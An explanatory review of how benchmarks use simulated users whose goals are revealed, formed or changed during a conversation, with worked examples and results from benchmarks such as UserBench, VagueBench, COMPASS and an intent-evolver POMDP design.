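# Simulated users whose goals are revealed, formed or changed during the conversation

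## What a simulated user is and how its goal can move

A simulated user is a program, usually a language model following a written prompt, that plays the person an AI agent is serving. The agent, which is the system being tested or trained, talks with the simulated user, may search the web or run code, and then delivers a result such as a software patch, a shopping recommendation or a document. Researchers use simulated users because conversations with real people are slow and expensive to collect, and because a real person can't try ten different agents without being influenced by the earlier conversations.

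Designers usually give the simulated user a goal and hide it from the agent. The agent has to find out what the user wants before or while doing the work, whereas in an ordinary benchmark the first message contains the whole task. In the simplest designs the goal stays the same. In several designs from 2026 it can change, because the simulated user starts without knowing all of it, takes part of it back, or drops one task for another, as real people do. But a result can only be right or wrong against some standard, and when the goal changes, the standard may change too.

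### The loop and the planted answer

Before the conversation starts, the designer writes down a complete goal or an ideal result, called the target. The simulated user's instructions contain all or part of the target, but its opening message leaves most of it out. The agent responds with a question, a draft or a finished result, and the simulated user replies. This repeats until the agent commits to a result or the turns run out. A scorer then compares the result with the target. The scorer may be a verifier, which is a program that checks the result mechanically (for example, by running a test suite or looking for an exact match with a stored answer), or another language model acting as judge.

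The simulated user in *LHAW* (2026) is a simple one. Its prompt contains the full task, the vague version given to the agent, and a list of the parts that the designers removed. When the agent asks a question, the language model compares the two versions and supplies the missing information exactly. The simulated user in *PersonaForge* (2026) is given more material, including a persona, memories and a scenario. To avoid sounding like a second assistant, it must write short messages and ask one question per turn. Both designs deliberately give the user information that the agent lacks. In *PersonaForge*, the agent sees only the user's messages and the output of its own tools.

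The target is there to make scoring easier. A conversation can branch at every turn, so two agents given the same opening line may soon be having quite different exchanges. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, observe that this branching makes ground truth (a standard of correctness fixed independently of the agent) hard to define, and that benchmark designers have resorted to language-model judges of uncertain reliability. A planted target solves part of this problem because the correct answer stays the same however the conversation develops. If the target comes from an existing dataset with its own verifier, scoring requires no language-model judge.

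A planted answer is also useful in experiments on oversight, which test whether someone who knows less than an AI system can still judge its work. If the experimenter records only that the non-expert approved, nobody can tell whether the approval was justified, so the experimenter needs an answer that the judge lacks. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, built a shopping benchmark of this kind, in which a simulated shopper who understands only some of a product's features picks one item from the agent's five recommendations. The researchers know which item is the target, so they can check separately whether the agent recommended it and whether the shopper chose it. If they had scored the shopper's satisfaction instead, a shopper who was happy with the wrong item would have counted as a success. Because the shopper is a program, the benchmark measures how well agents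 inform a simulated non-expert and can't establish how well people judge.

### The notation, in plain words

*Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (Dai, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a notation that fits most of these designs. In it, x* is the target, i_t is the goal state at turn t (what the simulated user wants, or knows that it wants), and h_t is the conversation history. The whole situation at turn t is the triple (x*, i_t, h_t), and the agent sees only h_t.

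The initials in the title stand for "partially observable Markov decision process". In a decision process, an agent acts repeatedly, and each action changes the situation it faces next. "Partially observable" means that the agent can't see part of that situation, here x* and i_t, and must guess it from the transcript. "Markov" means that the present situation contains everything needed to calculate how likely each possible next situation is.

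In each turn, the agent sends a message and either commits to a task, which ends the conversation, or carries on. If it carries on, one language-model step writes the user's reply from i_t, the history and the agent's message. A second step, which Dai and colleagues call the intent evolver, then produces the next goal state, i_{t+1}, using the target, x*. In their equations, the step that writes the reply does not take x* as an input, which matters because a user whose goal state is still vague should not be able to give the full specification. In one of their shopping tasks, x* is a particular toy excavator, and the vaguest opening goal state is "I need something to keep him busy". Over the conversation, i_t becomes a more specific description of the excavator, while x* never changes.

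Dai and colleagues also measure the agent's understanding of the task separately from its ability to carry it out. After each turn, they ask the agent, in a thread outside the conversation, to rank fifteen candidate specifications, one of which is x*. The scorer can then track the agent's guess from turn to turn, without penalizing an agent that understands the request but programs poorly.

Saying that a simulated user "wants" something is shorthand for describing its goal state, which is stored data. The form of this data varies. In *DISCOVERLLM*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) store the set of requirements that the user has become aware of so far, while Saracay and colleagues store the set of product features on which the shopper has formed a preference.

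### One flyer, four kinds of movement

Suppose a parent asks an agent for a one-page flyer for the school fair. In the designer's target, the fair is on Saturday 20 June, from eleven to three, on the school field, and the flyer must stay legible on the school's black-and-white photocopier and should look hand-drawn. A verifier can check the page count, the date and, with some effort, the contrast, but a judge has to assess whether the flyer looks hand-drawn.

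In the simplest case, the parent knows all of this but hasn't said it. Disclosure is telling the agent part of a goal that the user already holds. The parent gives the date of the fair when asked for it, and mentions the photocopier when asked about printing. Tack and colleagues describe a goal as a function (the task, here making a flyer) with arguments (date, place and so on), and they mark which arguments the agent has heard. Disclosure adds to the marked arguments and changes nothing else. This case is the easiest to score because the parent wanted everything in the target from the first message, so an agent can fairly be faulted for guessing the date when it could have asked.

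The parent could instead start with a less complete goal, knowing the date and place but having only a feeling that the flyer should look cheerful. If the agent asks "What style would you like?", the parent has no answer. Kim and colleagues make it a rule that the simulated user can express only what is already in its goal state. A draft with hand lettering or a question that names the option ("should it look hand-drawn?") can change the goal state, and the parent can then ask for the hand-drawn look outright. Kim and colleagues store such wishes in a tree that runs from broad to specific. The scorer now checks both how much of the target the parent came to know and how much of it the finished flyer satisfies. An agent that happens to use hand lettering only in the final version gets credit for satisfying the wish but not for helping the parent discover it.

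Different strategies work in the two cases. Saracay and colleagues point out that opening with many questions is a good strategy when the user can answer anything. Most of those questions are wasted on a parent who doesn't know the answers yet.

Revision replaces part of the goal that the user has already stated. The parent gives the date as 13 June and three turns later writes that the field is taken that day, so it will have to be the 20th. The parent could answer a question about the date at either point, but the answers would differ. A flyer the agent made in between, with the 13th on it, was correct at the time. Any score therefore has to refer to a particular turn, and Tack and colleagues attach a turn number to the correct answer in their definition of a goal. In their experiments, they score only the end of the conversation. They take the final value from an existing task with a known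 answer, have a language model invent a different earlier value, and let the simulated user "change its mind" back to the original. The dataset's own verifier then checks for 20 June. Dai and colleagues hold x* fixed throughout, and they list preference drift and contradiction among the behaviours of real users that their simulated user can't reproduce.

In a goal switch, the parent leaves one task for another within the same conversation, for example by saying "Now write the email to the other families." The date and place still apply, but the photocopier no longer matters, so an agent that keeps adjusting the contrast has missed the change. The flyer's target contains only some of the answers the parent needs for questions about the email, so the designer needs either a second target or a different order of events. Tack and colleagues change the order. In their scheme, the parent would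 first ask for something related, perhaps a list of stalls, and then for the flyer, whose answer is known. They don't score the work on the earlier task.

A single turn can combine these movements. "Make it the 20th, and it has to survive the photocopier" revises one item and discloses another. Researchers also don't always distinguish between them. The intent state in Dai and colleagues' model records which aspects of the goal the conversation has "revealed, refined, or left implicit", which covers both a parent who knew what they wanted but held it back and a parent who did not yet know. Tack and colleagues count disclosure alone as "evolving" intent, although by their own definition the underlying intent stays fixed when the user discloses something.

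A transcript often doesn't show whether a user's goal was revealed, formed or changed during the conversation. If the parent writes "black and white, please" on turn four, the parent may have known this all along or realised it on seeing a colour draft. The designer of a simulated user can find out by looking up the goal state, but a human user has no such record.

### Discovery and construction

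A goal can become definite through discovery or construction. In discovery, the user comes to hold a preference that the designer had already written into the target, such as the hand-drawn look, which the parent did not know about at first. In construction, the user comes to hold a preference that no target contained beforehand. Suppose the agent, unprompted, draws a fox in a party hat at the top of the page, and the parent is delighted and now wants the fox on the posters too. If another agent had drawn a hot-air balloon, the same parent might have ended up wanting the balloon. The final goal then depends on what the agent did along the way, which is called path dependence. The scorer can still check the date, but it has no information about the fox, and researchers dispute whether the original target or the parent's final goal should count.

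The terms used in these papers do not always match the definitions used here. Kim and colleagues say that they model discovery, not construction, and their agent can bring out only what the simulated user is already disposed to want. Saracay and colleagues say "construct" throughout, but their model is also discovery by the definitions used here, because each preference their shopper forms takes its value from a target item x* chosen in advance. If the target boot is narrow, a shopper who learns about width will come to want a narrow boot, whichever agent explained it. As a practical test, the process is discovery if the designer could have written down the user's final preference before the first message.

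The idea that people build preferences while choosing comes from psychology. Slovic reviewed the evidence in *The Construction of Preference* (1995). If a preference existed before anyone asked about it, two equivalent ways of asking should reveal the same one. Lichtenstein and Slovic tested this with gamblers at a Las Vegas casino. One bet offered an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips, the other a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79, with some risk of loss in each. The gamblers chose the two about equally often, but 87% of those who chose the safer bet then set a higher selling price on the other. Bettman, Luce and Payne (1998), in *Constructive Consumer Choice Processes*, argue that because shoppers have limited capacity to process information, they often have no well-defined preference and construct one using whatever strategy the task invites. Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999), in *Economic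 Preferences or Attitude Expressions?*, cite Slovic's paper and a 1991 paper by Baruch Fischhoff for the implied claim that people have no preferences at all in the economist's sense. Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2012) take a less sweeping position in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*, where they hold that people derive specific preferences from more basic values. Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999), in *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, conclude that measuring a preference is more like helping to build it than uncovering one that already exists.

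Slovic's claim is disputed, and he himself reports two sets of market experiments in which repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency finally made the reversals disappear. Under a rival hypothesis, people behave inconsistently in unfamiliar tasks but find stable preferences with practice. Ferreira and Gravel, in *Revealing preference discovery*, call the evidence for this mixed, though choices did settle down with experience in several experiments. *The Synthesis of Preference* summarises a critique by Simonson, who argues that researchers overstated the effect by favouring methods likely to produce it, and that inherent preferences are common. Slovic's claim is about choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, which is only partly true of the flyer. The parent looks up the date of the fair, so a target fixed in advance represents it well. But the parent may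 never have thought about how a flyer should look, so the designer who writes "hand-drawn" into the target is assuming a preference that a real parent might have formed only on seeing the fox.

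## Revealing a fixed goal piece by piece

In the mildest designs, the simulated user has its whole goal from the first turn and only reveals it gradually. The designer chooses a rule for when the user reveals each piece, and that rule determines what the test measures. A user that reveals pieces on a schedule eventually gives the agent everything, so the test measures how well the agent fits late information into work it has already begun. If the user reveals pieces only in answer to questions, the test mostly measures whether the agent asks.

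### One piece per turn

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) introduced a scheduled design that much later work reuses. It splits instructions from existing single-message benchmarks into pieces called shards. In one instruction, a school arithmetic problem, Jay can build 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants to know how long it will take to have 60. In the split version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, and later messages supply the rate, the total and the melting. The answer is five hours, because Jay gains only 12 snowballs an hour, but an agent that answers before it is told about the melting will probably say three.

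A valid split keeps all the information in the original instruction, states the main aim in the first piece and divides the rest as finely as possible with little rewording. The remaining pieces must also make sense in any order. A language model proposed the splits, and the researchers tested them by giving models the original instruction, the pieces as a single list, and the same list shuffled. They dropped any instruction whose score on either list fell below 80% of its score on the original, and edited the rest by hand. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) applies the method to questions that chain several facts together. Their pieces need a fixed order because a later piece may refer back to "that person". The splitting rules also had to be stricter because the language model sometimes leaked an intermediate answer into a piece.

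A small language model plays the user. It sees all the pieces and reveals at most one per turn, choosing the one that best fits what the agent has just written. The agent's questions can therefore change the order, but the user reveals the pieces even if the agent asks nothing. The agent isn't told that more pieces will follow. Whenever it proposes a full answer, the program scores that answer, and the conversation ends at the first correct one or when the pieces run out. An early wrong answer carries no penalty, so it can only do harm by affecting later answers.

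Laban and Hayashi compared three conditions: the original instruction, all the pieces in one message as a bulleted list, and the pieces spread over several turns. The list serves as a control because it contains the same information as the conversation, in nearly the same words. Across six kinds of task, 15 models scored 95.1% as well on the list as on the original, so the rewording lowered scores only slightly. In the split conversations, their scores fell by 39% on average. *Found in Conversation* (2026), a paper on training small models to close this gap, uses the list score as the ceiling for the same reason.

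Most of the loss came from inconsistency, as the models could often still do the task but not reliably. The researchers ran every instruction ten times per condition. They call the 90th-percentile score "aptitude" and the distance between the 90th and 10th percentiles "unreliability". Splitting the instruction lowered aptitude by 16% on average and raised unreliability by 112%. A good run and a bad run of the same split instruction differed by about 50 points.

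Laban and Hayashi attribute much of this to agents that propose a complete solution too soon, fill the gaps with assumptions and then rely on their own earlier attempt. One of their further tests supports that explanation. When the user restated every piece in a last message, GPT-4o's average on four of the tasks rose from 59.1 to 76.6, still below the 90.9 it scored when given only the list. In both cases the final message contained everything the agent needed, so the remaining difference must come from the conversation before it. In translation, however, scores hardly changed when the user supplied a document two sentences at a time, since a new sentence rarely alters the translation of the earlier ones. Scores seem to drop when a late piece changes the whole answer, as the melting does.

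One objection is that few people reveal a request one fact at a time. Laban and Hayashi accept that this can look adversarial, and they reran 31 instructions split into two to eight pieces. Unreliability rose even with two pieces. They tested only GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, so the result is weak evidence about newer models. In other respects, their simulated user is easier to deal with than a person, because it never gives up and always supplies everything the task requires by the end.

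### How later models do

These figures are from 2025. The paper won a best paper award at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, according to Microsoft's *Lost in Conversation*. Other researchers have since repeated the measurement. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* describes a rerun by Laban's team in which the average loss fell from 39% to 33% and some models lost only 10 to 20% on Python tasks.

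*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reused 414 of the original tasks to test eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. Average accuracy was 91.7% when the models received all the information in one message and 55.4% when they received it over several turns. This relative loss of about 40% doesn't rule out progress since 2025, because two of the eight are older models with 8 billion parameters, and the paper scored only the last response, whereas Laban and Hayashi accepted a correct answer at any turn.

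The average also hides large differences between tasks. GPT-5.6 Luna fell only from 96% to 93% on code, but from 94% to 43% on database queries. Five of the eight models scored either 42% or 43% on the split database tasks. Such similar scores would be a strange coincidence if they reflected how well each model follows a conversation, so something in the split versions may limit what any model can achieve.

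Chen and colleagues also found that accuracy dropped by another 4.4 points when they inserted two user messages that only clarified a requirement the user had already given. Proposing a change to the requirement caused a larger drop, even when the user then rejected the change. Splitting is now also used to produce training data. *Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces* (2026) reports that models trained only on split arithmetic problems also improved on other datasets with long contexts.

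### A constraint that may appear at any turn

In *COMPASS* (Qin, Bai and colleagues, 2025), simulated users reveal their goals on a less regular schedule. The agents plan trips to American national parks by searching a database of real hotel and flight offers. One user asks for the cheapest six nights near Death Valley for at most $1,400, and only later mentions that the hotel must be within 40 km of the park and have air conditioning.

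At each turn, a program decides at random whether the user will reveal another hard constraint, with a probability between 0.4 and 1 that depends on how forthcoming the designers have made that user. The program then rewrites the simulated user's prompt to match. Constraints that are still hidden don't appear in the prompt, so the language model can't reveal them early or answer questions about them. If an agent asks about air conditioning before that constraint is in the prompt, it learns nothing, even though the user supposedly needed air conditioning all along. The control is fairly reliable, as human checkers found mistakes in revealing information in only 4% of 198 replies.

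These tasks have definite correct answers, as arithmetic problems do. Qin and colleagues find them by searching every combination in the database, discarding those that break a constraint, and ranking the rest by what the user wants to minimise or maximise. For the Death Valley trip, 51 packages qualify and the cheapest costs $1,062.60. Only the final plan counts, even though an early recommendation without air conditioning may have looked fine when the agent made it.

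Qin and colleagues grouped conversations by how many turns the user took to reveal the last constraint, and agents did worse when it took more turns. This agrees with the results from split instructions, but it is weaker evidence because a task with more late constraints will usually be harder as well as take more turns. The study didn't separate the effect of the delay from the effect of the difficulty.

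### Pieces the agent has to ask for

In the designs described so far, an agent could do well without asking anything. *UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) makes questions matter. Its simulated user is planning a trip and has several preferences for each part of it, but at first gives only the basic facts, such as the destination and the need for a flight and a hotel. The agent can talk to the user, search a database or choose an option.

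A language model sorts each of the agent's messages into one of four types. If the agent asks a concrete question about a preference that the user holds, the user reveals it. If the question is concrete but no such preference remains, the user replies that it has none or may already have mentioned it. If the agent asks something general, such as whether the user has any preferences for the car, the user replies that the question is too vague. The user responds to any other message with ordinary conversation that reveals no preference. After three turns in a row without a successful question, the user brings up one of its remaining preferences at random, so that an agent that asks poor questions doesn't get stuck.

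Even then, the user only hints at what they want. Someone who wants a direct flight might say that their schedule is packed and that they want to spend little time in transit. The agent has to work out what this implies for the flights on offer, so it may choose wrongly because it never asked or because it misread the hint.

Qian and colleagues tested eleven models. The agent received 1 point for the best option, 0.8 for another that satisfied every preference, and 0 otherwise. When the agent could name only one option for each part of the trip, GPT-4o had the highest average score, 0.33. Claude Sonnet 4 uncovered the most preferences by asking, but only 26% of them, and scored slightly lower than GPT-4o. Some weaker models relied heavily on preferences the user volunteered. Qwen3-8B, for example, learned 18% of the preferences this way and 11% by asking.

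The researchers then let agents name several options and scored only the best one. GPT-4o's score rose to 0.71, but the share of preferences it uncovered fell from 27% to 15%. It had evidently covered more possibilities without learning more about the user, which can be seen only by checking the record of released preferences as well as the final choice.

VagueBench, which Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) present in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, has a stricter release rule and no unprompted hints. They took 4,930 complete requests from users of a commercial assistant and removed information in two steps, first making only the purpose unclear and then removing most of the details too. One request was shortened to "Palo Alto Japanese food", when the user wants restaurant recommendations near University Avenue for a business meal, at about $120 a head and preferably with a private room.

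Each hidden piece of the goal has a set of trigger keywords and a prepared reply. For the budget, the keywords include "price" and "spending". A language model matches questions to keywords by meaning, so the agent needn't use the exact word. The simulated user reveals only what the question matches, a principle that Zhang and colleagues call minimal disclosure. If a question clearly covers two pieces, the user reveals both, whereas the user in *UserBench* reveals one. If nothing matches, the user gives a stock answer such as "you decide for me".

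This makes the conversations easy to reproduce, but it also makes the simulated user oddly literal. In one example, an agent that asks whether there are any requirements for the meal is told only the occasion. Most people would probably mention the budget and the private room too. Since the simulated user in *UserBench* also deflects general questions, both benchmarks favour agents that ask about topics one by one.

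Zhang and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and none opened with a question on more than 11% of the vague requests. Two human annotators thought a question was warranted for at least 96% of them. But the annotators saw the complete request beside the vague one, which made the missing information easy to notice. The milder version of the vague requests keeps 77% of the information on average. For example, an agent that responds to "Work on this article, five bullet points, focusing on the economic implications" by writing a summary will usually be right.

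After training, Qwen3.5-27B asked questions on 88% of the milder vague requests and 91% of the vaguer ones, up from about 2%. It asked on only 5% of complete requests, where there was nothing to find out. A prompt that merely encouraged questions did much worse, with the model asking on 38% to 47% of vague requests and 43% of complete ones.

It is less clear how much the questions improved the answers. Zhang and colleagues score an answer from 0 to 1 by how well it covers the target without adding unsupported assumptions. Training raised this score by 0.29 on the vaguest requests, 0.15 on less vague ones and 0.16 on complete ones. Complete requests have no hidden information to recover, so some of the improvement must come from something else, which could account for the entire gain on the less vague requests.

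### Clean scoring and an obliging user

A fixed goal keeps scoring simple, however much the conversations differ. Researchers can also give the agent the whole goal in one message and measure how much worse it does when the goal is revealed over a conversation. If the simulated user reveals pieces only when asked, researchers can count how many the agent obtained and compare that with how well it used them.

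Zhang and colleagues use the fact that the goal is fixed to simplify training. Before training, they map out possible conversations, with several candidate questions at each point. They reward a question for the pieces of the goal it recovers and for how good the final answer can become afterwards. Two conversations that have recovered the same pieces count as the same point on the map, whatever order the questions came in. This shortcut is safe only because the questions can't change what the user wants. If the goal were path-dependent, two users who answered the same questions in a different order might need different results.

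The drawback is that the simulated user can answer every question about its own goal. In *UserBench* and VagueBench, a sufficiently specific question about a hidden preference is meant to succeed every time, so an agent with enough turns can uncover everything by working through a checklist. Qian and colleagues' standard settings even reward each successful question with 0.2 and don't penalize taking longer. Zhang and colleagues are more careful. They measure how many pieces the agent recovers per turn, penalize length during training, and check whether the agent asks needless questions when a request is already complete. But they apply the same penalty to a question anyone could answer as to one a real customer wouldn't know how to answer.

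One of the stock replies in VagueBench is "I haven't decided yet", which means only that the question matched nothing on the simulated user's hidden list of preferences. The user never goes on to decide. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a shopper's preferences may emerge or change during a conversation, and say they fixed the list to make the test reproducible. An agent trained with this user practises finding the right question, but gets no practice at helping someone who doesn't yet know what they want.

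## Letting a vague goal sharpen towards a hidden target

To simulate someone who doesn't yet know what they want, a designer needs a goal state that can change and a rule for changing it. Dai and colleagues leave the rule to a language model, the intent evolver, which is given the target and updates the goal state. Because the target stays fixed, results are as easy to score as with a user who knows exactly what they want from the start. But the scores also depend on how the model updates the goal state, and the researchers' own test suggests that this matters a good deal.

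### From "something to keep him busy" to an excavator

For each target, a language model writes three openings in the user's voice. For the toy excavator, the abstract opening asks only for something to keep the boy busy. The moderate one is "I want a fun toy that'll hold his attention". The concrete one asks for "something exciting for a little kid who loves big construction vehicles" and adds that quiet toys soon bore him. The researchers choose one opening as the first goal state. Even the concrete one doesn't mention an excavator, so the agent still has something to find out.

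The model that writes the user's replies has instructions to answer in one or two sentences and volunteer nothing. It may reply that it isn't sure or has no preference yet if a question goes beyond the current goal state. The update model then writes the goal as the user would now put it. It may move the goal as far towards the target as the conversation justifies, but it must leave the goal unchanged if the last turn added nothing, and it may not add details the conversation hasn't touched on.

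Suppose the agent asks the parent with the abstract opening whether a truck or a puzzle would suit the boy better. The goal state mentions neither, so the parent isn't sure. The update model has access to the target, which is a truck, and now that trucks have come up, it may rewrite the goal as "a toy truck that will keep him busy". From the next turn, the parent can ask for a truck. An agent that commits straight after its first question doesn't benefit from this update.

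This is discovery, since every new detail comes from the target. The update model estimates how much the user has learned, with no separate rule for whether a question, an example or an explanation would help more. To check that the goal moves towards the target, Dai and colleagues measured the share of the target's words that had appeared in the user's messages. This share rose throughout the conversation in all three of their task sets, which confirms that the goal becomes more specific, but not that it does so at a real shopper's pace.

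### Scoring a guess among fifteen

The three task sets come from existing benchmarks. In Shopping-MMLU, the user wants a particular product. GDPVal contains professional assignments, such as drafting a letter of intent to buy a commercial property, and Terminal-Bench contains command-line programming tasks.

The agent only has to identify the task. After each turn, it ranks 15 candidates, made up of the target and 14 alternatives. For shopping, the alternatives are the first 14 Amazon results for a search that fits the target. For GDPVal and Terminal-Bench, a language model creates them by changing details of the target, such as the client, the price or the number of training steps. The researchers also asked for rankings without any conversation, to check whether the true task stood out among the generated alternatives. It ranked first 3.2% of the time on GDPVal and 6.9% on Terminal-Bench,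 compared with 6.7% expected by chance.

The normalised rank, r, converts the target's place in the list to a number between 0 and 1:

r = 1 − (place − 1) / 14

The reward uses the value of r when the agent commits, and charges for the number of turns, T:

reward = 1.5 × r − 0.02 × T

If an agent commits at turn 8 with the target in third place, r is 12/14, or 0.857, and the reward is 1.286 − 0.16 = 1.126. If it commits at turn 2 with the target in sixth place, r is 9/14, or 0.643, and the reward is 0.964 − 0.04 = 0.924. The slower agent earns more because moving the target up one place is worth as much as saving just over five turns. The limit is 15 turns, so the penalty for asking more questions is small if they move the target up the ranking.

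As a baseline, an agent that shuffled the candidates at random and committed on its first turn would earn 0.73 on average under this formula.

### Early commitment and misplaced confidence

Dai and colleagues tested 14 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting. The same models might do better with reasoning on. The average share of conversations in which the agent ranked the target first was:

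| Task set | Abstract opening | Moderate opening | Concrete opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping-MMLU | 22.0% | 24.3% | 27.9% |
| GDPVal | 27.6% | 38.7% | 88.0% |
| Terminal-Bench | 32.2% | 41.5% | 78.1% |

The concrete openings for professional work must include the exact file name and the main quantities, which make the candidates much easier to tell apart. Shopping is a severe test because a shopper's concrete opening may fit several search results, but only one listing counts as correct, even if the shopper would have been happy with another.

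With abstract openings, the agents earned average rewards of 0.64 on shopping, 0.75 on GDPVal and 0.76 on Terminal-Bench. These are close to the 0.73 for random guessing, although the agents ranked the target first far more often than chance. So when they didn't rank it first on the shopping tasks, they must often have ranked it well down the list.

A lack of shopping skill doesn't fully explain the models' difficulty with vague requests. All 14 models scored between 81% and 88% on the ordinary version of the shopping benchmark, which gives the agent the full request, whereas their average normalised rank for the vague requests ranged from 0.28 to 0.81. On the other two task sets, more capable models tended to identify the task better, but capability left much of the difference between models unexplained.

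The agents were told to ask short, targeted questions until they were confident, but GPT-5.4 committed after an average of only 1.2 to 2.4 turns, depending on the task set. The Claude and Gemini models took roughly four to six turns, and Qwen3.5-9B took 6.4 to 8.5. Each model's timing was similar across the three task sets, so it seems to depend more on the model than on the task.

Longer conversations didn't guarantee better results. Qwen3.5-9B earned the lowest shopping reward, 0.25, despite its long conversations. The reward and the share of correct first choices can also rank agents differently. GPT-5.4 earned 0.71 on shopping with only 12.9% of its first choices correct, while Qwen3.5-27B earned 0.68 with 32.3% correct. The reward gives credit for near misses, but that credit matters little to a customer whose agent buys only the first item on its list.

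For five of the models, the researchers could also measure certainty. They labelled the candidates A to O in a fresh random order each turn, asked the agent for a single letter, and read off the probability it assigned to each. From these probabilities they calculated the entropy, scaled so that 0 means complete certainty about one candidate and 1 means an even spread over all fifteen. Combining certainty with correctness gives four outcomes:

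- *Confidently correct*: the target is first and entropy is low.
- *Lucky correct*: the target is first but entropy is high.
- *Confidently wrong*: another candidate is first and entropy is low.
- *Honestly uncertain*: another candidate is first and entropy is high.

An agent counts as "confident" when its entropy is below the median over all the conversations, so the label means only that it was more certain than usual. On shopping with abstract openings, GPT-5.4 was confidently wrong in 43% of conversations and honestly uncertain in another 44%. Overconfidence can't fully explain why it committed early, because it often did so while its probabilities were still widely spread. Its entropy barely fell over the conversation.

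A larger model wasn't reliably better at recognising its own mistakes. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen3.5-397B was confidently correct in 27% of conversations, against 11% for the 9B version. But it was also confidently wrong more often (18% against 5%).

### Training with the simulated shopper

Dai and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-9B on shopping in two separate ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate 500 conversations, each the best of five attempts. In reinforcement learning, it talked with the simulated user itself and received the normalised rank as its reward. There was no penalty per turn, but it lost 0.5 if it reached the 15-turn limit without committing. Both methods trained the model on concrete openings, and the test used abstract ones.

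| Result on the shopping test | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Target ranked first | 15.2% | 19.6% | 23.6% |
| Average turns | 8.9 | 7.2 | 7.9 |
| Confidently correct | 11.0% | 9.0% | 16.9% |
| Lucky correct | 4.0% | 10.6% | 6.7% |
| Confidently wrong | 53.0% | 30.9% | 18.8% |
| Honestly uncertain | 32.0% | 49.5% | 57.5% |

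The reward rose about two and a half times with either method, but from a very low base. The reward formula implies that reinforcement learning moved the target from around eleventh place to around eighth on average, which is where random ordering would put it. The clearer improvement is that the model made fewer confident mistakes. Before training, it became more certain as the conversation went on, often about the wrong product. After training, it was less certain overall and right more often. In over half of conversations, however, it still committed to a product while it was both wrong and unsure, with about seven turns left on average.

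This training and testing used the same kind of simulated user, so some of the improvement may come from learning that user's habits. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested for this problem by training copies of one small model with different simulated users. One user was a language model told to play a person, and another was a model fine-tuned on messages that real people had sent to chatbots. The two resulting agents scored almost the same when tested with the role-playing user, 88.5 and 88.7 out of 100, but with the fine-tuned user, the agent trained on role-play scored only 72.9 and the other scored 82.5. Suh and colleagues worked with fixed goals, so their result doesn't prove that the trained shopping agent would fail elsewhere, but testing it with a different simulated shopper would be an obvious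 next step.

### Removing the update rule

To test how much the changing goal state matters, Dai and colleagues removed the update model and left the user with its concrete opening throughout. On shopping, the reward rose from 1.00 to 1.22 for GPT-5.4, from 0.92 to 1.17 for Qwen3.5-9B, and from 1.00 to 1.19 for Qwen3.5-397B.

The conversations also became shorter. GPT-5.4 took 8.1 turns on average instead of 10.2, but each turn saved adds only 0.02 to the reward, so this explains only about 0.04 of its gain of 0.22. The rest came from ranking the target between one and two places higher. The evidence for shorter conversations is also weaker than that for higher rewards, because the difference in length was less than two standard errors for every agent.

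The researchers conclude that without gradual updates the user becomes too transparent, which lets agents identify the product earlier and more accurately. This explanation requires the frozen goal to be nearly complete already, and they do describe it as fully specified. But the concrete opening for the toy truck leaves out the excavator, and without the update model nothing can add it. A user frozen at that point should know less than one whose goal keeps moving towards the target, so agents might be expected to do worse with the frozen user. Perhaps the updates blurred details that the opening had stated clearly, since the update model must rewrite the goal in one or two sentences each time. The reported scores don't show which explanation is right.

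GPT-5.4's average of 10.2 turns with the update rule is also puzzling, because it is several times the 1.2 to 2.4 turns in the main results. The main results use abstract openings and the ablation uses concrete ones, but a more detailed request should give an agent less reason to keep asking. GPT-5.4 also didn't always talk for longer after a concrete opening. In a small comparison with human assistants, which also used concrete openings, it identified a packet of dog treats every time and earned an average reward of 1.477. A perfect ranking earns 1.5 before the penalty for turns, so it must have committed after about one turn.

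The ablation's turn counts with the update rule match those for simulated users in the comparison with human shoppers, so they probably come from the same runs. In those runs, every conversation with Qwen3.5-397B lasted 14 turns, which looks more like a turn limit than the agent's decision to stop. A different prompt or stopping rule could explain the longer conversations, but Dai and colleagues don't report one. The ablation's two conditions can still be compared with each other, but their turn counts shouldn't be compared with the main results.

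Whatever the explanation, changing the simulated user but not the agents raised rewards by about 0.2. That is more than half of the gain from training, though the two experiments used different openings. Dai and colleagues accept that their absolute scores are specific to one simulator design. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) makes the same point more generally, treating the simulated user as part of the measuring apparatus.

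Other benchmarks also show large effects when only the simulated user changes. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) kept GPT-5.5 as the agent and tried seven language models as the user on 375 customer-service tasks. The average reward ranged from 0.644 to 0.796. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), replacing Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.5 as the user changed the success rate of the same GPT-4o agent by nearly nine percentage points. The effect was smaller in *AppWorld-UL* (2026), a benchmark of agents that use software tools, where the main completion score had a standard deviation of only 2.2 points across user models.

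A user who reveals too much doesn't always raise the score, either. The most common fault Jain and Sandhu found was giving information before the agent asked for it. This hardly affected whether the agent succeeded, but in successful conversations it led the agent to make about one fewer tool call on average. The final reward in those tasks depends on completing the customer's request, so it can fail to reflect that the agent had less to find out. But in the shopping test, finding out what the user wants is the whole task. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, report that simulated users tend to give complete information too early, so a designer can't assume that a language model will withhold information as instructed.

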